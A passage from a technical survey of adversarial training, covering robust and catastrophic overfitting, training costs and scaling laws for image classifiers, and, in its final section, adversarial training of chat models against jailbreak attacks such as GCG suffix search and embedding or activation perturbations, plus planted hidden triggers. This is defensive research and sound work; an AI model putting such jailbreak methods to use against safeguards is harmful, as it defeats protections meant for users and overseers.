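Minimising the robust error on the training set is not enough to achieve these bounds. Montasser et al. (2019) showed that, for some families with VC dimension 1, every method that returns a single member of the family can fail. The new methods train many classifiers on random parts of the data and take a majority vote. Suppose 100 classifiers each misclassify an image under one perturbation, which is different for each classifier. Each classifier alone counts as a failure on that image, but the majority vote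 is correct under every perturbation.

For deep networks, these guarantees are still theoretical. They assume that training finds the exact minimum of the robust error, and the number of training runs can grow exponentially with V. Montasser proves that this growth is unavoidable for some families if the learner can use the data only through such training runs. The constants are also large. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that if each training example is held out in turn and a vote is trained on the rest, at most 60V of the held-out examples are misclassified under attack. A network that can fit any labels on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images has V of at least 50,000, so the bound permits an error on every image. The guarantees leave open whether voting over adversarially trained networks would improve their robustness on new data.

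### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that longer adversarial training often makes test accuracy worse, which seldom happens in ordinary deep learning. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, cutting the learning rate after 100 and 150 passes through the data, and measured errors under ten-step PGD throughout. Robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while robust training error kept falling.

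They found the same pattern on four datasets. The figures are robust test errors in per cent:

| Dataset and perturbation set | Lowest during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 |
| SVHN, ℓ2, 128/255 | 25.2 | 26.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4 | 31.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2, 128/255 | 56.8 | 62.5 |
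| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 |

For ImageNet, Rice and colleagues continued training a network that another team had released, so that row does not cover a complete training run. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) contrasts this gradual decline with catastrophic overfitting, the abrupt collapse that can occur in training with one-step attacks.

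Rice and colleagues tried smoother learning-rate schedules because the timing suggested that the sudden cut in the rate caused the problem. The curves became smoother, but the networks still overfitted, and no smoother schedule matched the lowest error of the original. Wider networks had lower best and final errors, but the gap between the two remained.

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues chose the checkpoint using 1,000 held-out training images, because choosing it by test error would use the test set for training decisions. On a smaller CIFAR-10 network this gave a robust test error of 46.9%, almost the same as the 46.7% of the best checkpoint. Other common remedies did worse when training ran to the end. Final error was 48.8% with cutout, which blanks out part of each training image, 49.1% with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, and 53%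 or more with penalties on large weights.

Early stopping also changed how researchers judged newer methods. The reported robust error of TRADES on CIFAR-10 was 43.4%, which looked like a large improvement over PGD training. But PGD training with early stopping reached 42.3% with the same network design and attack. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%, so much of its apparent advantage had come from choosing a good checkpoint.

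### What causes it

Researchers still disagree about the cause. One hypothesis is that training ends in a sharp minimum, where small changes to the weights greatly increase the loss. The worst-case losses on training and test images differ slightly as functions of the weights, so a sharp minimum of one can be a poor point on the other. Adversarial weight perturbation, a method from 2020, adds a second opponent who changes the weights by a small v:

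$$\min_\theta\ \max_{v}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\delta_i\in S}L(\theta+v,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

The value is low only if nearby weights also have a low loss. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports 56.17% accuracy under AutoAttack for a network trained this way, compared with 53.42% for a wider network from Rice and colleagues. The hypothesis therefore predicted a useful remedy, but this result is only moderate evidence for the hypothesis, because disturbing the weights also makes individual images harder to memorise, whatever the shape of the minimum.

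Another hypothesis is that overfitting comes from hard labels, which give one class a probability of 1. A perturbation can make a picture ambiguous, but the network still has to assign it to the original class with full confidence, and late in training it may do so by memorising the image. If so, larger perturbations should cause more overfitting. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports this trend on CIFAR-10, with mild overfitting at a radius of 2/255 and more severe overfitting at larger radii. But a larger radius also makes the task harder, so other hypotheses predict the same trend.

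Softening every label equally is not enough to stop accuracy under attack from falling. Wang and colleagues' standard settings include label smoothing, which moves a tenth of the probability away from the labelled class, and averaging the weights over recent updates, which is meant to find flatter minima. Without extra images, their CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under AutoAttack still fell from 54.37% to 45.29%. Labels that reflect how ambiguous each image is might work better, and averaging over a longer period would be a stronger test of the sharpness hypothesis.

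A third possible cause of overfitting is the mismatch between cross-entropy and the error count. When Robey and colleagues had the attacker maximise the margin by which the model was wrong instead, the late decline almost disappeared. However, Wang and colleagues eliminated the decline by adding images while still training with surrogate losses, so the mismatch can't be enough on its own to cause overfitting. It may make overfitting worse when data are scarce.

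*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) follows the test images that lose their robustness late in training and finds that the network still classifies their clean versions correctly. It suggests that the network memorises noise in the training images, which moves the decision boundary closer to these test images. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reviews several other theoretical explanations, including ones based on training dynamics and on the limited range of functions that a network can represent.

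Changing the perturbation set does not remove the problem either. According to *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025), training against a shifted data distribution, as Sinha and colleagues did, leads to the same overfitting. The paper attributes this to ignoring the statistical error of a finite training set, and accounts for that error in its training objective.

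### More images, real or generated

More images should help if a shortage of data is the underlying problem. Carmon and colleagues tested robust self-training, the method that Raghunathan and colleagues also used, with TRADES and 500,000 unlabelled images resembling those in CIFAR-10. Compared with TRADES alone, accuracy under their strongest attack rose from 55.4% to 62.5%, and clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. Ordinary training on the same enlarged set gave no robustness, so the extra images improved robustness only when combined with worst-case training. On SVHN, using the true labels of 531,000 extra images instead of guessed ones improved accuracy by at most one percentage point.

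Rice and colleagues also tried training with the unlabelled CIFAR-10 images. The robust error of their best checkpoint fell to 40.2%, but the error varied so much late in training that the final checkpoints averaged 47.1%, so they still needed early stopping.

Wang and colleagues generated new images with an existing diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10's training set. They kept the number of classifier updates the same however many images they generated. Each batch contained 30% original and 70% generated images. The table gives percentage accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The best checkpoint is the one with the highest PGD accuracy on held-out images.

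| Generated images | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37 | 45.29 |
| 50,000 | 55.71 | 48.85 |
| 100,000 | 58.85 | 53.42 |
| 200,000 | 59.91 | 59.11 |
| 500,000 | 62.76 | 62.77 |
| 1 million | 63.35 | 63.50 |
| 50 million | 64.53 | 64.51 |

With 500,000 or more generated images, early stopping makes almost no difference, and longer training starts to help. With 20 million generated images and larger batches, extending training from 400 to 2,400 passes raised final accuracy from 63.84% to 67.30%. Without generated images, doubling training from 400 to 800 passes slightly lowered final accuracy.

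As the number of generated images grew, accuracy on the training images fell while test accuracy rose. The network could no longer fit all its training images, and this replaced poor performance on new images as the main obstacle. This probably explains why the gains in the table level off, and why a larger network trained for longer on 50 million images reached 70.69%. The quality of the generated images matters as well as their number.

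These results also limit what one can conclude about CIFAR-10 from the Gaussian theorem. Schmidt and colleagues suggested that the dataset might be too small to train a standard network robustly. The diffusion model was trained only on the 50,000 original photographs, so any information its images contain about the classes comes from those photographs and the model's design. A lower bound that holds for every learning method also holds for one that trains a generator first. CIFAR-10 therefore contains enough information for much higher robust accuracy than ordinary adversarial training achieves.

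### When adversarial training lowers robust accuracy

With very little data, adversarial training can give lower accuracy than ordinary training, even under the attack used in training. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang show this in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* for what they call directed attacks, which concentrate on the part of the input that identifies the class. Their examples are a black 2-by-2 square placed anywhere on a CIFAR-10 image, and motion blur or a change of lighting applied only to the bird in a photograph. These changes are all visible but leave the true class recognisable.

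They prove the effect for linear classifiers with fewer training examples than dimensions. One coordinate equals +r/2 or −r/2 according to the label, and the others are noise. The opponent can shift only the informative coordinate. Adversarial training moves the two classes of training points closer together along this coordinate, so a classifier that maximises the margin relies more on chance differences in the noise. Those differences separate the few training examples but don't help classify new ones.

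An example has r = 12, 1,000 dimensions, 50 examples and noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the opponent can shift the informative coordinate by 4.5, the theorem's formula gives a robust error of about 2% after ordinary training and about 30% after adversarial training at the same radius. The true rule, which uses only the informative coordinate, has no robust error. The result also holds for small ℓ1 balls, where the strongest attack puts the whole change on that coordinate, but it does not cover the usual ℓ∞ attacks on images.

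The bird experiments started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet. Adversarial training against lighting changes raised the robust error with fewer than about 200 training images and lowered it with more. Against motion blur, it hurt with 20 images but helped with 50. Weak attacks can't explain these results, because the tests for masks and blur covered every allowed change and the lighting test searched a fine grid. In the small-sample experiments, adversarially trained networks changed their answers slightly less often under attack, but made so many more mistakes on clean images that the total error rose.

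Early stopping did not remove the harm. Searching more thoroughly for the worst mask during training increased it, because the masks covered the informative part of the image more effectively. Anyone with a few dozen images and an attacker who can hide or blur the object should therefore compare adversarially and ordinarily trained models on held-out attacked images before choosing a method.

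## Computing cost and what more computing buys

The most robust CIFAR-10 networks are large and train for a long time on generated images. Each update also takes several times as much computing as an update in ordinary training, because the attack has to finish before the weights can change.

### Counting the passes

An ordinary update needs a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute its gradient. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass because it computes two gradients at each layer, one with respect to the layer's input and one with respect to its weights. An ordinary update therefore takes about as many operations as three forward passes.

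Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, count each attack step as another full update, so training against k-step PGD costs k + 1 times as much as ordinary training, or 11 times for ten steps. But the attack only needs the gradient with respect to the image. If the software skips the weight gradients, an attack step costs two forward passes instead of three, and the ratio becomes

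$$\frac{2k+3}{3}$$

This gives 7.7 for ten steps and 5.7 for seven. Bartoldson and colleagues arrive at 9 for ten steps because they train with TRADES, which also processes the clean image. The table counts everything in forward passes:

| Part of one update | PGD training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Ten attack steps | 20 | 20 |
| Clean output, for use in the attack | 0 | 1 |
| Forward passes for the training loss | 1 | 2 |
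| Backward pass for the weights | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 23 | 27 |
| Multiple of an ordinary update | 7.7 | 9 |

Shafahi and colleagues needed 780 minutes for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 5,418 minutes for seven-step PGD training. The ratio of 6.9 falls between the 5.7 and 8 predicted by the two ways of counting.

According to *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020), certified defences and adversarial training each often made training about ten times as long. Plain interval training should take less computation than that. Its bounds take about two forward passes, so an update on the bound alone takes roughly as much computation as two ordinary updates. Methods that combine intervals with PGD have to compute both the bounds and the attack. Worst-case training of a smoothed classifier can take far more computation, because the attack runs on several noisy copies of each image.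 With eight copies and ten steps, each update takes about as much computation as 61 ordinary updates.

### Reusing the gradient

A single backward pass can produce the weight gradient and the image gradient together. "Free" adversarial training, the method of Shafahi and colleagues, uses both:

1. Take a batch of images and add the perturbation left over from the previous batch.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass, and compute both gradients.
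3. Update the weights with one gradient. Move the perturbation by ε along the sign of the other, and clip it to the ball.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the same batch, m times in all, then go on to the next batch.

To keep the total number of updates the same, the method makes only 1/m as many passes through the data. The perturbation is always slightly out of date, since its gradient belongs to the weights before their latest change. Repeating batches also lowers clean accuracy when m is large. These are the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, in per cent, under 20-step PGD with ten restarts:

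| Training | Clean | Under attack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01 | 0.00 | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45 | 33.41 | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.83 | 40.73 | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96 | 46.33 | 785 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.25 | 45.53 | 5,418 |

The method also made adversarial training on ImageNet practical with much less hardware. An earlier team had used 128 data-centre GPUs to train against a 30-step attack. Shafahi and colleagues used four GPUs for about two days and reached 43.4% accuracy under PGD at a radius of 2/255.

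With perturbations of up to 4/255, the free method no longer matched PGD training. A 50-layer network trained with the free method kept 31.8% accuracy under attack, compared with 36.3% after training against two-step PGD, which took 3.5 times as long. A 152-layer network trained with the free method reached 36.0%. By the reported timings, it took about 30% less time to train than the 50-layer network trained with PGD, but it needs more computation for each prediction.

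### One step from a random start

Wong and colleagues suspected that free training worked mainly because its perturbation does not start at zero. They therefore changed the one-step attack to start from a random perturbation in the ball, take one signed step of 1.25ε and clip the result. They estimated that one epoch of their method (one pass through the training data) takes as much computing as two epochs of ordinary training.

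On CIFAR-10 they combined several methods with a fast training schedule and tested them with 50-step PGD and ten restarts:

| Training at 8/255 | Clean | Under attack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from zero | 85.18 | 0.00 | 12.4 |
| One step of 8/255, random start | 85.32 | 44.01 | 12.3 |
| One step of 10/255, random start | 83.81 | 46.06 | 12.2 |
| One step of 16/255, random start | 86.05 | 0.00 | 12.1 |
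| Free, m = 8 | 78.38 | 46.18 | 20.9 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46 | 50.69 | 68.8 |

"Fast is better than free" concludes that one-step adversarial training is as effective as PGD training. One-step training does match the 45.8% robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues, but PGD training on the same fast schedule scores 4.6 points higher than one-step training.

Most of the speed-up came from changes other than the one-step attack. The fast schedule raises and then lowers the learning rate over a short run, and does much of the arithmetic in half precision. Seven-step PGD training took nearly 83 hours in its original form, with a different network. On the fast schedule, it reached 45% robust accuracy in 17.5 minutes, and one-step training did so in 6.3 minutes, so the one-step attack accounts for a factor of less than three.

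One-step adversarial training produced real robustness in at least one case. Exact verification, which masked gradients can't affect, proved 96.8% accuracy at a radius of 0.1 for a small MNIST network trained this way, compared with 96.7% for a PGD-trained network of the same design.

On ImageNet, one-step training took 12 hours on four consumer GPUs, while free training took 52 hours. With perturbations limited to 2/255, robust accuracy was about the same (43.4% for one-step training and 43.3% for free training). At 4/255, one-step training had slightly lower robust accuracy (30.2% against 31.1%). Its clean accuracy was 3.5 points lower at 2/255 and 5 points lower at 4/255. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) points out that both fast methods assume an ℓ∞ limit on the perturbation.

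### Catastrophic overfitting

The two zeros for one-step training in the last table are cases of catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports a CIFAR-10 run at 8/255 in which this happened around epoch 23. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy under FGSM, the attack used in training, jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so anyone tracking only FGSM accuracy would have thought the model had improved.

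They explain the collapse by a loss of local linearity. FGSM finds the exact worst ℓ∞ perturbation if the gradient is the same everywhere in the ball. To measure how nearly this holds, they compare the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point η in the ball around it:

$$\mathbb E_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

This "gradient alignment" is 1 if the loss is linear within the ball, and near 0 if the two gradients are almost perpendicular. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. Before that, the average loss under PGD had never exceeded the loss under FGSM by more than 5%, so a single step had been enough.

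A network can lower its training loss by curving the loss surface so that the single step no longer finds a harmful perturbation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse even in a network with a single layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies fine noise, and setting it to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters responsible in deep networks.

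Andriushchenko and Flammarion disagree with Wong and colleagues about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues thought that training needs perturbations from all over the ball, whereas FGSM started from zero produces only corners. To test this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with PGD but moved every perturbation to a corner. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for normal PGD training, so perturbations from the rest of the ball aren't essential.

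The random start shortens the perturbation because clipping cuts off part of the step. The average length matches a plain FGSM step of about 7/255. Training with exactly that step, no randomness and early stopping gave a robust accuracy of 45.4%, almost the same as the 45.6% with a random start. A shorter step stays closer to the region where the loss is nearly linear.

The random start only delays the problem. In experiments, it raised the largest workable perturbation radius from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255. Free training and two-step PGD also collapsed, at larger radii.

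Stopping training before robustness collapses preserves some of it. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step attack on one training batch after each epoch and stopped training when accuracy under that attack dropped. For FGSM with zero initialisation, this gave 38.9% robust accuracy, but only 71.1% clean accuracy.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion instead add a penalty, GradAlign, equal to one minus the gradient alignment. It prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 even at 32/255, but training takes about three times as long as FGSM training, or roughly as long as seven-step PGD training. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) reduces the penalty to random noise on the input image and attributes the benefit to better local linearity. *SORA* (2026) lists methods that adjust the step size during training, including one that adjusts it separately for each image.

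GradAlign does not prevent robust overfitting. A 200-epoch run did not collapse, but training for more than 30 epochs slightly lowered robustness on test images. Catastrophic overfitting does not occur in every setting. On ImageNet, FGSM training did not collapse at perturbation sizes of 2/255 and 4/255. At 6/255, the version with a random start collapsed after three epochs and the plain version did not, which is the reverse of the usual order. Andriushchenko and Flammarion lacked the resources to repeat this experiment.

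### Recent work on the collapse

Some recent papers look for signs that come before the collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* found that a few one-step perturbations already lower the loss instead of raising it, which means that the loss has begun to curve. It proposes penalising these abnormal examples, which adds negligible computation.

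Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved checkpoints of FGSM training every 25 to 100 batches instead of once per epoch. Accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11% in about 75 batches, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. In the 200 to 300 batches before this collapse, the direction of the training attack gradually turned away from that of PGD. A running average of the weights kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD.

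Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from their average to their collapsed values. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along the way, while robustness fell by 69–77%. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely affects the training loss, so training does not correct the drift. Pan proposes resetting the weights to their average whenever accuracy under PGD drops on held-out images. Combined with a new one-step method, this prevented the collapse in every run and reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it reached 27.15%, slightly above a multi-step reference that needed about twice as much computing.

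The measurements are more convincing than the theory built on them. The theory assumes that the drift has no preferred direction. Pan concedes that this assumption fails for plain FGSM training, where resetting the weights doesn't help, yet the measurements came from that training. A flat training loss is also hard to reconcile with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's finding that FGSM accuracy doubled within one epoch. The comparison with other methods uses their published scores, without retraining the models.

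Other work describes what the network has learned after the collapse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* reports that the network loses almost all the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a trigger pattern in the training data and the network learns to react to it. On this view, the one-step perturbation acts as the trigger, which would fit the observation that collapsed networks classify FGSM images better than clean ones.

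### A scaling law for robustness

Attacks that need less computing reduce the total computing needed to train a given network. Bartoldson and colleagues instead kept the method fixed and studied the effect of using more computing. In more than 230 training runs, they trained eight WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on CIFAR-10-like images from seven generators, using ten-step TRADES at 8/255. Each generator supplied 30 or 100 million images, and each run used between 5 and 100 million of them, almost always only once.

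They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero if they match. The seven generators ranged from 1.65 to 35.54. With N for the number of parameters, D for the number of training images and F for the FID, their main formula, with the fitted constants, is

$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}$$

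L is the TRADES loss on attacked test images. A larger network shrinks the first term, and more training images shrink the second. Neither reduces the third term, which sets a minimum loss and is higher when the training images are poor. The formula also predicted the losses for two generators not used to fit it. It failed for the worst generator, so a more complicated formula was fitted to cover all seven.

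A run takes about 7,822 × N × D operations, compared with about 6 × N × D for a language model trained without adversarial training. TRADES accounts for a factor of nine in this ratio, and most of the rest arises because a convolutional network applies each weight at many places in the image.

For a fixed computing budget, the loss is lowest when N grows as the 0.48th power of the budget and D as the 0.52nd. With ten times the computing, the network should therefore be about 3.0 times as large and trained on about 3.3 times as many images. Two other fitting methods gave exponents for N and D of 0.56 and 0.43, and of 0.47 and 0.53. With the worst images, the exponents were 0.73 and 0.27, since adding more bad images helps little. A network half the optimal size needs only about 10% more computing to train to the same loss, which is worthwhile for anyone who will run it often.

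Bartoldson and colleagues then used the law to choose new training runs. The previous best network, by Wang and colleagues, had 267 million parameters and scored 70.69% under AutoAttack. According to the law, it was too large for its training data. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same amount of computing, scored 71.59%. The team also matched the earlier score with 20% less computing. Another network, trained on 300 million generated images and no photographs, reached 71.7%.

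The largest run trained a network with 366 million parameters and produced the 73.71% that still leads the leaderboard. The paper gives two figures for the run's training data, 500 million samples and 300 million unique images. Both are correct, because training used many of the images twice. It also used one real CIFAR-10 photograph for every seven generated images. By the cost formula, the run took about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 1/28 of what Bartoldson and colleagues estimate for the language model Llama 7B.

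The difference between samples and unique images affects the test of the law, because the law counts images that the network sees once. It predicts about 73.7% accuracy for this run with D = 500 million and about 73.0% with D = 300 million. These predictions are for a PGD attack under which accuracy is usually about one point higher than under AutoAttack, so the network did one or two points better than the law predicted. The photographs mixed into the training data may explain some of the difference.

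### The plateau and the 10³⁰ estimate

For the largest run, the three terms of the law are about 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56, so the third term, the floor, makes up most of the remaining loss. Using ten times as much computing would shrink the first two terms by about a quarter and raise accuracy by about 2.4 points. Perfect images would raise accuracy by about 4.3 points with the same network size and number of images.

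With perfect images and unlimited computing, the loss would fall to 0.48, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 90% on a straight line that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to their results. With their best actual generator, the loss would fall only to 0.56 and accuracy would level off at about 84%. They estimate that, even with unlimited real images, reaching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 leading GPUs.

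The plateau is uncertain by several points. The more complicated formula has a loss floor of 0.52, or about 87% accuracy. Both formulas assume perfect images, which no run used, and both extend the line from loss to accuracy well beyond the measured losses. The human study's figure of 90.46% only weakly supports the plateau because it doesn't measure how robust people are.

The figure of 10³⁰ operations, about 700 million times the computing used in the largest run, is much less certain. With the published constants, the formula gives 88.7% at 10³⁰ operations and never rises above 89.8%, so strictly it never reaches the human estimate. Near this plateau, a small change in the target greatly changes the computing needed. Stopping two points below the plateau instead of one would cut it by a factor of about 370. The estimate shows that the current recipe can't reach human level at any realistic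 budget, but it doesn't show how much computing a different recipe would need. The vision transformer of Wu and colleagues, for instance, already scores higher than the largest run.

### Other evidence on scale

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, came to a similar conclusion from 320 CIFAR-10 models. They varied the network size, loss, activation function, number of attack steps and length of training, with and without a million generated images. The best AutoAttack accuracy at each level of computing grew only as the 0.01 power of the number of operations (R² = 0.76), while electricity use grew as the 0.95 power. At those rates, ten times as many operations would raise accuracy from 60% to 61.4% and use about nine times as much electricity.

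An exponent rounded to 0.01 could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.015, and a power law with no upper limit would eventually predict accuracy above 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues' law predicts slightly more improvement from extra computing, probably because they increased the number of images along with the size of the network, while Debenedetti and colleagues had at most one set of a million images. In both studies, better training data was among the most useful changes. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) cites both as evidence that scale alone is not a full solution for images.

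Neither law covers ImageNet, where robust accuracy has risen substantially since the first low-compute runs. Free training reached 31.1% robust accuracy at 4/255 in tests by Wong and colleagues, while the leading network on the RobustBench list of May 2026 reaches 59.68% under AutoAttack, a stronger test. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* claims a further large gain from a giant network and web-scale data. These networks differ in design, data and training method as well as size, so the gains can't be attributed to computing alone. Bartoldson and colleagues recommend testing their law with vision transformers on ImageNet.

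Extra computing can also go into each prediction instead of training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports large gains in robustness from relatively little extra computing per answer, mostly in tests on small models that take both images and text. The gains depend on training that lets the model apply its security instructions to attacked inputs. The paper suggests adversarial training as one way to do this, mainly for models in security applications, because adversarial training can lower accuracy on other data.

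## Worst-case training of language models

A language model reads a prompt as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and writes its answer one token at a time. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and an opponent looks for a version of the request that the model answers anyway. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) tested 33 models against 18 automated attacks. Every model did badly against at least one of the attacks, although each attack had a low success rate on at least one model.

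The success rate is the share of attacked prompts on which the model complies, usually as judged by another model. Rates from different papers are hard to compare. Mazeika and colleagues could change the rate by up to 30% under an older method of judging answers just by letting the model write more or fewer tokens.

### An objective for text

Each training example has a harmful request x, a refusal y_s and a harmful answer y_h. Most later work uses some version of this objective:

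$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E\big[-\log p_\theta(y_s\,|\,\hat x)+\log p_\theta(y_h\,|\,\hat x)\big]-\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim U}\big[\log p_\theta(y\,|\,x)\big],\qquad \hat x=\arg\max_{x'\in N(x)}\log p_\theta(y_h\,|\,x')$$

Here p_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model writes y in reply to x, N(x) is the set of versions of the request that the opponent may use, and U is a set of ordinary questions with good answers. The first term makes the refusal more likely, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The last term keeps the model useful, because without it a model could reach a low loss by refusing everything.

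The inner search looks for the prompt that makes one particular harmful answer most likely, which need not be the prompt with the highest training loss. The game is therefore not zero-sum, and Danskin's theorem doesn't apply even if the search is exact. A low loss also guarantees less than it does for a classifier. If the model gives each of 500 wordings of a harmful answer a probability of only 0.001, it still complies half the time.

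The set N(x) is hard to define because the opponent has to preserve the meaning of the request. Adding the word "never" to "take these tablets with food" reverses the instruction, while a complete rewording can keep its meaning. Neither a limit on the number of changed tokens nor a norm ball separates the two cases. Researchers therefore search more convenient sets: strings of tokens, or small changes to the vectors that represent the tokens or inside the network.

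### Searching over tokens

Mazeika and colleagues trained a model against GCG, a gradient-guided search for a string of tokens to add to the request. One search took 20 minutes on a data-centre GPU for a model with 7 billion parameters. Running eight new searches per update for 500 updates would have taken about 1,300 GPU-hours.

Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2) saves time by reusing old attacks, as "free" adversarial training does for images. It keeps a pool of 180 attacked prompts and improves eight of them with five search steps before each update. Every 50 updates it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. The whole run took 128 GPU-hours.

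R2D2 also trains on UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations, to keep the model useful. The second term of its loss is −log(1 − p_θ(y_h|x̂)) instead of log p_θ(y_h|x̂), so this term has little effect once the harmful answer is unlikely. Lowering the answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduces R2D2's term by only 0.01, whereas it reduces log p_θ(y_h|x̂) by 4.6.

R2D2 helped less against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, which rewords the whole request. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training may need to include several different attacks.

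### Changing the embeddings

A language model first turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. The loss has a gradient with respect to these vectors, so PGD works on them as it does on pixels. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, let the opponent add a separate change δᵢ to the embedding E(xᵢ) of each token:

$$N(x)=\{E(x)+\delta:\ \|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every token } i\}$$

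They set ε at 5% to 10% of the average length of an embedding and search in ten steps. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), uses the objective above, with UltraChat as the ordinary data. They also tried R2D2's second term, but none of the models they trained with it was both robust and reasonably useful. Because log p has no lower limit, they add cut-offs to stop training from pushing the first two terms too far.

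Their other method, CAPO, needs no ordinary data. With p₀ for the original model, it measures how far training has shifted the odds from the harmful answer to the refusal:

$$h=\log\frac{p_\theta(y_s\,|\,\hat x)}{p_0(y_s\,|\,x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y_h\,|\,\hat x)}{p_0(y_h\,|\,x)}$$

CAPO minimises (h − 1/(2β))². At β = 0.25 the target for h is 2, so the loss is lowest when the odds of a refusal have risen by a factor of e², or about 7.4. The finite target limits how far the model moves from the original, which makes it less likely to refuse everything.

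R2D2 needs 2,570 forward and backward passes to attack one prompt, while CAT needs 20. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that R2D2 uses at least 299 times as many passes as CAT over a whole training run, but they assume 2,000 updates for R2D2, while Mazeika and colleagues report 500. With 500 updates, the ratio would be about 75. The difference in GPU time is smaller still, because GPUs run many passes in parallel. *MixAT* (2025), which introduces a later method, lists 128 GPU-hours for R2D2 and about 13 for CAT on models of the same size.

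### Changing the hidden activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains a model against attacks on its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. The model can be written as g_θ(f_θ(x)), where f_θ maps the prompt x to the activations at some layer and g_θ maps those activations to probabilities for the answer. The opponent adds a change δ of limited ℓ2 norm to f_θ(x).

*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) uses an untargeted attack, which maximises the loss on the desired answer and so needs no example of the failure that training is meant to prevent. In tests on images and text, the method improved robustness to hidden triggers planted in the training data and to new classes of attack. The paper also reports cases where techniques meant to increase robustness made models less robust to new failures.

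Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, aim the attack at a harmful answer instead:

$$\min_{\delta}\ L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y_h\big)$$

The perturbations change the activations of four evenly spaced layers at once, each with its own limit, and only at the positions of the prompt. To keep Llama-2 useful, the researchers alternated this training with ordinary training on UltraChat. For Llama-3, they instead penalised the KL divergence between the original and trained models' predictions on UltraChat, which generally worked better.

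On Llama-3-8B, the most successful of six attacks worked on 48.8% of prompts before any of this training. Refusal training without attacks reduced the figure to 14.3%, and adding attacks on embeddings and activations reduced it to 6.8%. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The Llama-3 experiment did not include embedding attacks alone, so it doesn't show how much the activation attacks contributed. On Llama-2, the combined method used over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 and about 36 times fewer GPU-hours.

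### Attack success and over-refusal

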